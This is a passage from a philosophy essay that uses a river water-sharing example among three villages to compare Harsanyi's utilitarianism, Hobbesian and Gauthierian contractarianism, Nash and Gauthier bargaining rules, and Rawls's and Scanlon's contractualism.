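- The social ranking, meaning the one that somebody makes when judging what is best for society, also accords with expected utility theory, with utilities U.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equally good. This condition is called Pareto indifference, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

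It follows that there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that makes the reason for adding fairly easy to see, and its main step carries over to the river. Suppose that Middle and Lower might each get a pond, and that each cares only about its own. We could toss one coin for both, so that heads gives each village a pond and tails gives neither village one. Or we could let heads give a pond to Middle alone and tails give one to Lower alone. Each village has an even chance of a pond in both arrangements, so everybody is indifferent, and by Pareto indifference the arrangements are equally good. Since the value of a toss is the average of the values of its outcomes, we get

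½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(Middle only) + ½U(Lower only).

If we set the value of "neither" at zero, the value of giving ponds to both villages is the value of giving one to Middle plus the value of giving one to Lower. The sum therefore comes from averaging over probabilities. Harsanyi tacitly assumed that we can freely recombine what different people get, as with the ponds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that mathematicians can prove the theorem without this assumption, but the proof is less intuitive and the weights may no longer be unique.

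An egalitarian, who values equality in itself, can object to this step. When we toss a coin for both villages together, they end up equal whichever way it lands, but when we toss to choose between them, one will get a pond and the other won't. The egalitarian therefore has a reason to prefer the first arrangement, even though neither village does.

Another doubt concerns the probabilities, which the theorem treats as given. Lower expects a drought and Middle doesn't, so they might bet a cart of grain on the weather. Both would welcome the bet because each expects to win. A natural extension of Harsanyi's condition says that society should accept anything that some people think will benefit them and no one thinks will harm them, so if Upper doesn't care either way, the bet would count as an improvement. But at least one village has misjudged the odds, and the bet only moves grain from one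 to the other. As Mongin and Pivato discuss, Harsanyi's results hold when everyone faces known probabilities but do not extend to people who each have their own.

The theorem also leaves the weights open. With Pareto indifference alone, a weight can be zero or negative, and a negative weight would count a village's happiness against a plan. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato describes what follows from stronger assumptions. If society must rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it must also rank the prospect strictly higher when at least one person strictly prefers it, every weight is positive. If, in addition, for each person there is some choice that matters to that person alone, the weights are fixed except for a common factor, but they need not be equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them equal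 by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. But we can apply this principle only if we can already tell when two people are equally well off.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Harsanyi derived his utilities from preferences among gambles, while utilitarians want to add up welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities might not measure welfare. Suppose the table's numbers measure welfare, but the villagers are cautious, so their utility is the square root of their welfare. The equal rota then has a total utility of 7.35, the exemption 7.34 and the weighted rota 7.16. The equal rota is now the best plan, even though another plan has greater total welfare, and all of Harsanyi's assumptions can still hold. Such a rule is prioritarian, meaning that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone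 worse off.

To close the gap, a utilitarian could argue that people should be neutral about risks to their welfare. A moderate amount of welfare for certain would then be just as good for someone as an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. The philosopher John Broome points out that this is hard to believe at first sight.

Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a different reply. They assume an observer who already adds up welfare, and whose judgements about prospects satisfy expected utility theory and respect everyone's shared preferences. They prove that the welfare numbers in this observer's sum must be utilities of Harsanyi's kind. The cautious villagers illustrate why. Each prefers 4 points for certain to an even chance of 0 or 9, since the square root of 4 is 2 and the average of the square roots of 0 and 9 is 1.5. But someone who adds up expected points gets 13.5 for the three villages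 if they all gamble and only 12 if they don't, so would recommend a gamble that no village wants. A utilitarian who finds this unacceptable has to measure welfare as Harsanyi does.

Greaves goes further and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to any one exact quantity. Similarly, if we say that one box is twice the size of another, we might mean its side length, surface area or volume, and until we choose, there is no fact about which is right. On her view, Harsanyi chose a measure where earlier utilitarians had left the matter open, so he can't have confused it with another one they had in mind.

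There are other measures. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. If the answer is four, they value a year in poor health at a quarter of a year in good health. This assumes that every additional year adds the same amount to a life. Harsanyi's measure avoids that assumption and is supported by an attractive theorem. Still, Bentham listed intensity and duration separately from certainty, which suggests he thought the size of a pleasure didn't depend on gambles. Sen and Weymark were right that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism in Bentham's sense, though Greaves may be right that Bentham never defined it precisely enough for any argument to establish it.

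### Comparing one village with another

Once we settle how to measure each village's welfare, we still need interpersonal comparison to put the villages on a single scale. Suppose we multiply Lower's numbers by four. The equal rota then totals 36, and the weighted rota and the exemption total 30 each, so the equal rota becomes the right plan. Lower still ranks the plans as before and would accept and refuse the same gambles. Its choices for itself therefore can't show us whether to use the old numbers or the new ones.

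The economist Lionel Robbins pressed this difficulty in the 1930s. Earlier economists had argued that an additional pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, so a progressive income tax would increase total welfare. Robbins replied that we may observe that a man values each additional pound less as he gets richer, but we cannot infer from this how his satisfaction compares with someone else's. In a 1938 article he recalled the story of a Brahmin who heard Bentham's system explained and protested that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but he saw no scientific way of proving him wrong, and concluded that treating everyone's capacity for happiness as equal is an ethical judgement.

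According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, an essay by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, Robbins in effect brought back Pareto's rule that a change counts as an improvement only if nobody objects. The rule excludes failing to agree in case one, since every village prefers any of the three plans to no agreement. The same holds in case two unless a plan leaves some village with less than it would have had without an agreement, and with the table's figures no plan does. But compared with either of the other two, each plan is better for some village and worse for another, so the rule can't choose among them. Avoiding comparisons of welfare altogether therefore leaves the villages without the decision they came to make.

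Robbins's critics think he demanded too much proof. The economist David Pearce, in *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), blames logical positivism, the philosophical view that a statement is meaningful only if we can verify it by observation. He thinks economists did harm by applying this idea to welfare without enough reflection. We believe many things about other minds that we can't verify directly. If one farmer has a splinter in her thumb and another has lost his house, hardly anyone would hesitate to say that the second is worse off.

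Harsanyi gave a more exact reply. He argued that if two people are alike in every way we can observe, we have no grounds to suppose that one gets far more satisfaction than the other from the same things. Supposing so would break the ordinary rules for drawing conclusions from evidence, though it would not be a contradiction. If the two people do differ in some way, such as their sex, we still shouldn't assume that their capacity for satisfaction differs unless we have specific evidence linking the two. Harsanyi conceded that this second principle is weaker. The Brahmin's claim fails under either principle, unless he can produce evidence that caste affects how happy people can be.

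A more ambitious proposal is to find a natural unit of happiness. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, takes up Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If a step of this size is worth the same for everyone, we can count steps and add them across people. But people who make finer distinctions will have more steps between misery and contentment. If Lower's farmers could tell apart four times as many degrees of thirst, their thirst would count four times as much, though it is far from obvious that they would suffer more.

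Harsanyi also thought that his theorem did not need comparisons between people's utilities. He argued that someone whose social judgements satisfy his assumptions must act as if they made such comparisons, just as a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to uncertain events. Some philosophers believe that the theorem tacitly assumes these comparisons, and others that it implies them. Jacob Nebel, in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, defends Harsanyi against both groups. Even if Nebel is right, the villages learn only that their judgements must involve some set of weights, and they still have to decide whether Lower's weight is one or four.

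Of these replies, Harsanyi's appeal to ordinary evidence helps the villages most, and it may be enough for this decision. The exemption has the highest total unless we multiply Lower's numbers by more than two. The villagers can reject the idea that Lower's farmers feel everything more than twice as strongly as their neighbours without an exact scale. But if Upper gained only 13 from the exemption instead of 15, a factor of one and a third would bring the equal rota level, and it's hard to see how anyone could rule that out by observing people. Robbins's objection is therefore more serious when the totals are close.

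### The separateness of persons

The philosopher John Rawls raised a different objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought choosing the greatest total welfare would be a mistake even if we could measure and compare everyone's welfare perfectly, because utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

Rawls starts with a single person, who can reasonably go to the dentist today to avoid a worse toothache next month because the same person has both the discomfort and the benefit. He thinks utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own and weighs them against each other as one person would. If one farmer owned all the fields along the river, she would be right to send the water to the top field and collect 21 instead of 18. But Middle and Lower each get 3 points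 less under the exemption than under the equal rota, and neither of them gets to eat Upper's harvest.

Utilitarians answer that they know who bears each loss and count it in full, but that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. A valley is hard to run on any other basis. In a move from the exemption to the equal rota, Upper would lose 9 points so that Middle and Lower could gain 3 each, and few people who share Rawls's worry would let Upper veto it. They too think that one person's gain can justify another's loss, but they give more weight to the people who have least.

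Harsanyi's theorem gives another answer, because it does not begin by merging everyone into one spectator. Pareto indifference makes the social ranking depend entirely on individuals' own rankings. Harsanyi meant this condition to exclude any separate interest of the state, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say their own, stronger version expresses ethical individualism. Someone who cares about individuals in this way can still conclude that everyone's welfare should be added up.

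The other assumptions are easier to dispute. They require society to rank prospects as one rational person would, which the economist Peter Diamond questioned in 1967. Suppose there is a single pump, and it would be equally good to give it to Middle or to Lower. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Middle. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Lower a fair chance. The assumption seems harmless when I choose between two equally good meals for myself, because I treat nobody unfairly by not tossing a coin, but it seems doubtful when the choice affects two people. A utilitarian can reply that Lower's farmers would resent being passed over, and that their resentment belongs in the total. But this doesn't explain why fairness should matter even if the farmers never find out that no coin was tossed.

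Many utilitarians also expect that a society with the greatest total welfare would be fairly equal, since water usually does more good on a dry field than on a wet one. This is a reason to doubt that Upper would gain as much as the table assumes. But if the figures are correct, they already account for this effect, because they measure welfare rather than water.

A better defence of the exemption is that it creates enough welfare to make everyone better off. If Upper could give 4 points to each of the other villages, perhaps as grain, each village would have 7, more than the 6 it would get from the equal rota. Middle and Lower might well accept the exemption then. But the total is 21 whether the villages have 7 each or 15, 3 and 3, so a utilitarian who looks only at the total has no reason to insist that Upper share its gains.

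## Contractarianism: what the parties would agree to, and why agreements bind

If Upper paid for its exemption in grain so that every village ended up with 7, all three would prefer this to the equal rota, so a contractarian would expect them to agree. But Upper would use the water in the dry season and pay the grain after the harvest. By then Middle and Lower would have kept their side of the bargain, and Upper could either pay and have 7 or keep everything and have 15.

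Contractarians therefore have to explain both what the parties would agree to and why anyone should keep an agreement they would gain by breaking. The second affects the first, because Middle and Lower won't sign the grain pact if they expect Upper to keep the grain.

### The maxim that agreements must be kept

Lawyers answer the question of why agreements bind with a Latin maxim, *pacta sunt servanda*, or "agreements must be kept". Roman law had no such rule, as the legal historian Kaius Tuori explains in *Pacta sunt servanda*. One of the closest Roman statements is in the *Digest*, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian had compiled in the sixth century. There the praetor, a magistrate in charge of lawsuits, announces that he will uphold pacts unless they are malicious, fraudulent or contrary to law. Hyland (1994), in *Pacta Sunt Servanda*, points out that the praetor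 was only describing how he would run his court. A bare agreement usually gave people a defence but no right to sue. For example, if a creditor agreed not to collect a debt and then sued for it, the debtor could cite the agreement. Cicero, who had been a praetor, thought that an advocate could break a promise to appear for a client if his own child fell ill.

Church lawyers were stricter. At a council in Carthage in 348, Bishop Antigonus complained that another bishop had broken an agreement to divide their congregations. The council resolved that peace should be preserved and pacts respected. Pope Gregory IX included the ruling in his *Decretals* of 1234, and a later editor added, in an unofficial heading, that pacts must be kept "however naked", meaning however informal. Church lawyers thought of a broken promise as a kind of lie. The thirteenth-century cardinal Hostiensis wrote that God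 does not distinguish between simple words and an oath, though he made exceptions for fraud and for pacts that harm other people.

Agnieszka Kacprzak notes that some jurists still cited the Roman text against freedom of contract in the sixteenth century, but legal scholars accepted freedom of contract almost unanimously in the seventeenth. Hugo Grotius brought the principle into international law in 1625. According to Tuori, Samuel Pufendorf was the first to write the maxim in its present form, in 1672. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) now makes every treaty in force "binding upon the parties to it" and requires them to perform it in good faith.

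Middle and Lower could quote the maxim to Upper. But if Upper asks why agreements must be kept, they can't answer by quoting it again.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes tried to explain why agreements bind in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). His third law of nature is "that men perform their covenants made". By a law of nature he means a rule of reason that forbids us to do what would destroy our lives. He argues that if people don't keep their covenants, they remain in a state of war in which everyone has a right to everything.

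Hobbes then imagines an opponent, the Foole, who admits that people call breaking a covenant unjust but asks whether it is always unreasonable. If it is rational for each of us to pursue our own good, it should sometimes be rational to break our word, especially when the prize would put us beyond other people's power. The Foole's example is winning a kingdom, and although Upper's prize is smaller, 15 is still more than twice 7.

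Hobbes thinks an agreement isn't a valid covenant if neither side has performed and nobody can enforce it. The Foole's challenge therefore matters only when the other party has already performed, or when there is a power that can make people perform. In Upper's case, the neighbours have already performed by going without the water.

Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the person could foresee. Someone who does what would normally ruin him has acted unreasonably, even if he escapes by luck. Hobbes then argues that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. People would not knowingly accept an ally who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, so such a man can stay in their society only through their mistakes, which he can't reasonably count on.

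How well this works depends on what the others can do. If Upper keeps the grain, it gains 8 points once. If Middle and Lower then refuse to deal with it at all, Upper gets 1 point a year instead of 7 in case one, and loses more than it gained within two years. In case two it still gets 5 points a year, so its losses take more than four years to exceed the gain. But Middle and Lower also suffer without an agreement, so they may give in and return to the equal rota. Upper then loses only 1 point a year and stays ahead for eight years. A village with a strong fallback therefore has less to lose by breaking its word.

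Hobbes's reply is weaker still when nobody notices the breach. He argues that a covenant-breaker in effect "declares" that he thinks deceit reasonable, but a clever Foole would hide the breach. Upper could deliver half the grain and say that the harvest was poor. Hobbes would rather rely on a government that punishes people by more than they could gain from a breach. That would give Upper a good reason to deliver all the grain, but it works by changing the payoffs, and there is seldom anyone to punish states that break treaties in this way.

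### Hume's objection

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), criticised the claim that we have to obey a government because we, or our ancestors, agreed to it. He pointed out that almost all governments on record began with conquest or usurpation. He also denied that people consent to a government just by staying in the country, since a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

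Hume also thought he had a more philosophical refutation of the view that we must obey the government because we promised to. He argued that we must keep our promises because people couldn't safely trade or deal with one another if nobody kept their word. But people also couldn't live together without laws and magistrates. Hume concluded that we gain nothing by deriving one duty from the other, since society's needs support obedience as directly as they support keeping promises.

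The same argument applies to any attempt to make agreement the source of all obligation. The villages could add a clause to the grain pact promising to keep all the others, but Upper could ask why it should keep that one. Hume argues that the duty to keep a promise has to come from something other than a promise. He doesn't conclude that promises are worthless, and he calls the people's consent the best foundation of government where it exists.

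Hume's own foundation doesn't fully answer Upper either. Society might collapse if nobody kept promises, but it won't collapse because one village holds back some grain. Hume's sensible knave exploits the same gap.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to close the gap using self-interest alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he believed that we have to justify moral constraints to the people who are supposed to follow them. An argument that appeals only to people who already care about others would therefore not be enough.

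Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straight maximiser always does whatever has the highest expected payoff for her at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even if she could gain by cheating. She behaves like a straight maximiser with everyone else, so she is hard to exploit.

Suppose everyone can see which kind of person everyone else is. If Upper is a constrained maximiser, its neighbours will sign the grain pact and Upper will get 7. If it is a straight maximiser, they will insist on the equal rota and Upper will get 6. A straight maximiser will never get the chance to take 15, so Upper does better by being trustworthy.

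Koons (1994) sets out two conditions that Gauthier relies on. Everyone must be better off if all are just than if all are unjust, and people must be at least "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of telling whether another person is just or unjust.

We can work out how good the chance has to be in a simple case. Suppose pairs of farmers agree to clear each other's ditches. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. A farmer who cheats a cooperative partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Half the farmers are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise neither does any work. When one of them meets a straight maximiser, she is fooled 20 per cent of the time.

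A constrained maximiser then averages 1.8 with her own kind and 0.8 with straight maximisers, or 1.3 overall. A straight maximiser averages 1.4 with constrained maximisers and 1 with his own kind, or 1.2 overall, so constrained maximisers do better. But if recognition falls to 70 per cent and mistakes rise to 30 per cent, straight maximisers do better, with an overall average of 1.3 against 1.2.

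With these payoffs, the rate of recognition divided by the rate of mistakes has to be greater than (r + 1)/r, where r is the proportion of constrained maximisers. This threshold is 3 when they are half the population and 11 when they are a tenth. Gauthier's argument is therefore better at explaining why honesty would last in a valley that is already fairly honest than how it could start in one that isn't.

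Some critics doubt the argument even for people who can read each other perfectly. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) examines how Gauthier rejects the case for straight maximisation among such people and endorses the case for constrained maximisation. A common objection is that it may be rational to become a certain kind of person but irrational to act like one later. Suppose that Upper deters thieves by being the sort of village that would wreck its own sluice in revenge. That reputation may be useful, but if someone steals anyway, Upper gains nothing by wrecking the sluice. The critics argue that, similarly, Upper benefited from being trustworthy when it got the water, but now only loses 8 points by handing over the grain.

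Gauthier replied that if a disposition is rational, then so are the actions that express it. The sluice case makes this hard to believe as a general rule, but when Gauthier revised his theory in the 1990s, he drew on a difference between keeping the pact and carrying out the threat. After paying the grain, Upper is still better off than if it had never been trustworthy, since it has 7 rather than 6, but after wrecking its sluice, it is worse off than if it had never made the threat. Upper therefore gains over the whole course of keeping the pact. A determined straight maximiser will still ask why he should judge his action by the whole course, and I doubt that self-interest alone gives him a reason to.

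### What the parties would agree to

*Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) begins with Rawls's remark that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. Gauthier took this to mean that we can find fair terms by asking what rational bargainers would accept. John Nash's bargaining solution, published in 1950, gives one answer. It selects the plan with the largest product of gains, from those that leave nobody below their fallback. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product to measure mutual benefit in its proposal for AI systems.

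Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The parties never choose a plan if another would be better for all of them. Parties in identical positions get identical results. The units used to measure a party's utility don't affect the choice. Removing a plan that the parties would have rejected doesn't change their choice either. His proof allows the parties to agree on lotteries between plans, but here the villages choose only among the three plans.

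Gauthier's rule is called minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get from any plan that leaves the others with at least their fallbacks. If a party claims m, gets u(x) from plan x and has a fallback of d, its relative concession is

(m − u(x)) / (m − d).

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gets only its fallback. The bargainers choose the plan whose largest relative concession is smallest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* describes the same rule in terms of gains: the party that gets the smallest proportion of its possible gain should get as large a proportion as possible.

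Upper claims 15, and Middle and Lower claim 6 each. Under the weighted rota in case one, Upper gives up 5 of a possible gain of 14, a concession of 0.36. Middle and Lower each give up 2 of a possible gain of 5, a concession of 0.4, which is the largest.

| Plan | Nash product, case one | Nash product, case two | Largest concession, case one | Largest concession, case two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rota | 125 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
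| Weighted rota | 81 | 45 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Exemption for Upper | 56 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Nash's rule selects the equal rota in case one and the weighted rota in case two, while Gauthier's selects the weighted rota in both. Neither selects the exemption, which has the greatest total welfare.

Both rules avoid the problem of comparing one village's welfare with another's. If we multiply all of Lower's numbers by four, including its fallback, the Nash products in case one become 500, 324 and 224, so their order stays the same. The relative concessions don't change, because the factor of four cancels out. The same change led a utilitarian to switch from the exemption to the equal rota.

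But both rules depend on the fallbacks. With the others' fallbacks fixed at 1, Nash's rule selects the equal rota when Upper's fallback is between 1 and 3.75, the weighted rota between 3.75 and 6, and the exemption above 6. Gauthier's rule changes more slowly, but it too selects the exemption if Upper's fallback is 7. Upper therefore has a reason to dig a reservoir before the talks begin, even if it never intends to use it.

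Upper could also weaken its neighbours' bargaining position. Suppose in case two it threatens to foul the river if the talks fail, which would lower the other villages' fallbacks from 1 to 0. The exemption now has a Nash product of 90 and the weighted rota only 80, so Upper gets its exemption by making the threat. Gauthier tries to prevent this with a proviso that nobody may improve their bargaining position by making others worse off. Levine and colleagues similarly require agreements to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion, and Tuori notes that Roman jurists already treated contracts made under duress as void. These restrictions are sensible, but we need some view of what people may do to one another before we can apply them.

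Another weakness of Gauthier's rule is that a plan the parties would never agree to can change the result. Suppose that in case one someone proposes a dam that would give Upper 30 and leave Middle and Lower with 1 each. The dam's Nash product is zero, so it doesn't change the result under Nash's rule. But Upper can now claim 30, which makes its concession under the weighted rota 0.69, and Gauthier's rule selects the exemption instead. This gives Upper a reason to propose plans that the others would never accept.

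### When one side is stronger

Hobbes thought that unequal power should not lead to unequal terms. He argued that even if nature had made people unequal, those who consider themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. One of his laws of nature therefore forbids anyone making peace to reserve a right that they wouldn't be content for everyone else to have, which rules out the exemption. For things that people can neither divide nor use in common, he suggests that they might take turns and draw lots to decide who goes first, which is close to an equal rota. But his argument works only if the weaker side would rather fight than accept worse terms, whereas in case two Middle and Lower would get 1 each by holding out and 4 each from the weighted rota.

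Richard Braithwaite showed how awkward the results can be in a 1954 lecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. He imagined two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who must divide the evenings for practice between them. The trumpeter minds both playing at once less than the pianist does, so he has less to lose if they don't agree, and Braithwaite gave him more of the evenings. John Rawls replied that giving people as much as their threats can win is not a conception of justice.

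Rawls's own solution was to prevent people from using such advantages. *Utilitarianism and Contractualism*, a chapter of Peter Carruthers's *The Animals Issue*, explains that Rawls imagines people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own talents, desires or position in society. A villager behind the veil doesn't know whether she lives in Upper, Middle or Lower, so she can't use living near the source to demand more. She doesn't know her fallback either, so cases one and two look the same to her.

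Rawls thinks that people in this situation would use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst-off village gets 6 from the equal rota, 4 from the weighted rota and 3 from the exemption, so they would choose the equal rota. This doesn't always mean equal shares. A plan that gave Upper 20 and the others 7 each would be better still, because even the worst-off would have more than 6. (Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society and for goods such as income, so a single river is an extension of his theory.)

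It isn't obvious that people behind the veil should be so cautious. Someone who thinks she has an equal chance of living in each village expects an average of 6 from either rota and 7 from the exemption. If she is willing to gamble, she will choose the exemption, as a utilitarian would. Carruthers notes that many people think Rawls is arbitrary in ruling out this gamble.

One of Rawls's reasons is that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities, though this is hard to accept when there are just three villages of the same size. A better reason is that they have to choose terms they will be able to keep, whatever position they turn out to have. If someone gambled on the exemption and found herself in Lower, her fields would dry out every summer for the sake of Upper's harvest. She might well break the agreement, so the choice of terms again depends on what people can be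 expected to keep.

T. M. Scanlon does without the veil. In his view, moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for unforced agreement among people who want to reach one. Everyone knows where they live and what they want, but Upper still can't reasonably reject the equal rota just because another plan would suit it better, since every village could make a similar objection to any plan.

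Carruthers suggests that this test might let the worst-off reasonably reject a plan if some alternative would leave nobody as badly off as they would be. Middle and Lower can therefore reject the exemption, which gives them 3, because everyone would get 6 from the equal rota. They can reject the weighted rota for the same reason. Upper can't use this argument against the equal rota, because either of the other plans would leave somebody with less than 6.

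But we could instead compare the complaints by how much each village stands to lose. Upper loses 9 points if the villages choose the equal rota over the exemption, while Middle and Lower lose only 3 each if they choose the exemption. By that measure, Upper has the strongest complaint, and the villages should choose the exemption. Scanlon leaves room for judgement about which reasons count and how much. This makes his test more believable as a description of moral argument, but it also means that two people can apply it sincerely and disagree about the river.

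The two branches of the contract view disagree most clearly if Upper's fallback is 7. The equal rota would then leave Upper worse off than no agreement would. For a contractarian like Gauthier, Upper has no reason to sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places contractualists such as Rawls and Scanlon in the tradition of Kant. They think we owe each other terms we can justify, so Upper may still have to accept the rota.

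They then have to explain why Upper should care. Scanlon answers that people want to be able to justify their actions to others, and that moral education develops this desire. Carruthers thinks the desire is more likely to be innate, since humans depend on cooperation to survive. It seems common, as even scoundrels usually try to justify themselves. But self-interest can easily overpower it, and someone who lacks it is in much the same position as the Foole.

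### Those who cannot bargain

Now suppose a small hamlet lies below Lower. It has nothing to trade and is too weak to make trouble. The three villages lose nothing by using all the water, so self-interested bargainers have no reason to invite the hamlet to the talks. Nash's formula can't settle whether to include the hamlet, because we have to decide whose gains to multiply before we can use it.

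The same problem arises for young children, future generations, animals, and people with severe disabilities. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, and thought we would owe them kindness but not justice. Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn, and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Many people regard this as a decisive objection, since those who can't defend themselves seem to need moral protection most.

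Contractarians can reply that the bargainers care about some of these people. Upper's farmers won't sign a plan that ruins the valley for their own children. But this protects only people whom some bargainer cares about, so it does nothing for an orphan or for the hamlet.

Future generations may have some bargaining power because generations overlap. Hume observed that people don't leave the world all at once and make way for a new set, as silkworms and butterflies do, and he used this to explain why each generation can't make its own contract of government. A contractarian can add that today's farmers will need the help of younger ones when they are old, who will in turn need the help of people not yet born. Each generation therefore has some reason to leave terms that the next will accept. This gives only weak protection against slow damage, such as salt building up in the soil, which may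 not harm anyone until long after those who caused it are dead.

Another reply is to appoint trustees to speak for those who can't speak for themselves. This suits Scanlon, who can ask whether a trustee could reasonably reject a principle on someone's behalf. Rawls's veil could also hide which generation people belong to, or whether they have a disability. Choosers who might turn out to live in the hamlet would make sure it got some water. But self-interested bargainers have no reason to accept either a trustee or a veil. Someone who proposes either device already believes that the hamlet's interests count.

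Contractualists disagree about how far to extend this protection. Carruthers argues that animals have no direct moral standing, because the rules are for rational agents to make and follow. He does think rational agents would agree to develop enough concern for other people's welfare that each would do a fair share to relieve suffering. On this view, a man who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond does something seriously wrong, even though he has not interfered with anyone. Scanlon, by contrast, makes room for animals by holding that his test covers only what we owe to one another, and that cruelty to an animal can be wrong for reasons unrelated to agreement.

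## Whether the three are rivals or lead to the same answer

On the river, each of the three plans is the choice of at least one method, and the contract methods disagree among themselves.

| Method | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's test | Forbids the exemption, permits the equal rota | The same |
| Greatest total welfare | Exemption | Exemption |
| Nash's rule | Equal rota | Weighted rota |
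| Gauthier's rule | Weighted rota | Weighted rota |
| Rawls's maximin rule | Equal rota | Equal rota |
| Scanlon's test | Equal rota or exemption, depending on how we compare complaints | The same |

Some philosophers think such disagreements arise only because we stop reasoning too early. R. M. Hare argued that universalism becomes utilitarianism if we follow it through. John Harsanyi argued the same about a contract made behind a veil of ignorance, and Derek Parfit tried to combine versions of all three views in one theory.

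### Hare's argument from universal prescriptions

Hare set out his argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and revised it in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He begins with what he thinks moral words mean. If a farmer in Upper says "we ought to draw freely", she is prescribing an action, so if she means it she will draw freely when she can. She also commits herself to saying the same about every case with the same general features, no matter who is in which position. That includes an imaginary case in which she lives in Lower and has the wishes of someone there.

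Hare then claims that the farmer doesn't fully know what it is like to want water as badly as someone in Lower does unless she now wants, just as strongly, to have the water if she were in that person's place. Once she understands everyone along the river, she has a preference of her own to match each of theirs. The conflict between the villages has become a conflict between her own preferences, and she can settle it as she settles any other, by going with whichever side is stronger on balance. The prescription she can accept for every position is therefore the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total.

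If the payoffs measure the strength of preferences, Hare's farmer prescribes the exemption, which Kant's test forbids. The two tests differ because Hare lets a universal principle be as detailed as we like, provided it names no individuals. "A village may draw freely when it gains more than the others lose" meets this condition. Upper claims no special privilege under this principle, because Upper would have to let Lower draw freely if Lower stood to gain as much.

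Hare's claim about understanding is easy to doubt. A man may know exactly how much he would want to drive home if he were drunk, and still want somebody to take away his keys if that happens. Hare can reply that he counts only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, but this doesn't deal with sincere convictions. Suppose a farmer in Middle believes that his god forbids him to draw water on holy days. A neighbour with no religion can understand how much this matters to him, and still not want to go without water herself in the imaginary case where she shares his faith.

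Hare faced a more sinister version of this problem in 1963, when he conceded that his argument could not refute a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. By 1981 he counted the ideal as one preference among others, so it would have to be extremely strong to outweigh the victims' preferences. This gives the right verdict in any realistic case, but many people think the Nazi's wish should have no weight at all.

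The last step, from everyone's preferences to the greatest total, is open to Rawls's objection that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. The farmer may have taken on everyone's preferences, but she knows that three separate villages will live with the result. She could universally prescribe looking after whichever position is worst. This doesn't obviously conflict with the meaning of "ought", so Hare needs a further reason for treating other people's losses as if they were all hers.

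### The gamble behind the veil

Harsanyi's argument about the veil is separate from his aggregation theorem. He imagines someone choosing between societies, or plans, who has an equal chance of turning out to be any of the n people affected. She would then have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, she will choose the plan x with the highest value of

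(u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n.

This is the average utility. When the number of people is fixed, the plan with the highest average also has the highest total, so the chooser behaves like a utilitarian even though she cares only about herself. If a plan changes the number of people, the plan with the highest average may not have the highest total. A valley of 10 people with 6 points each has a higher average than one of 20 people with 5 points each, but a lower total.

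Rawls agrees that people should choose behind a veil, but not that they should gamble in this way. He denies that they have probabilities to work with. He thinks maximin suits such a choice when the chooser also cares little about gains above the minimum she can guarantee, and when the other options include outcomes she could hardly accept, such as losing her basic liberties. In the river case, the exemption may be worth the risk if 3 points means a dull diet, but Rawls's caution looks sensible if it means hunger.

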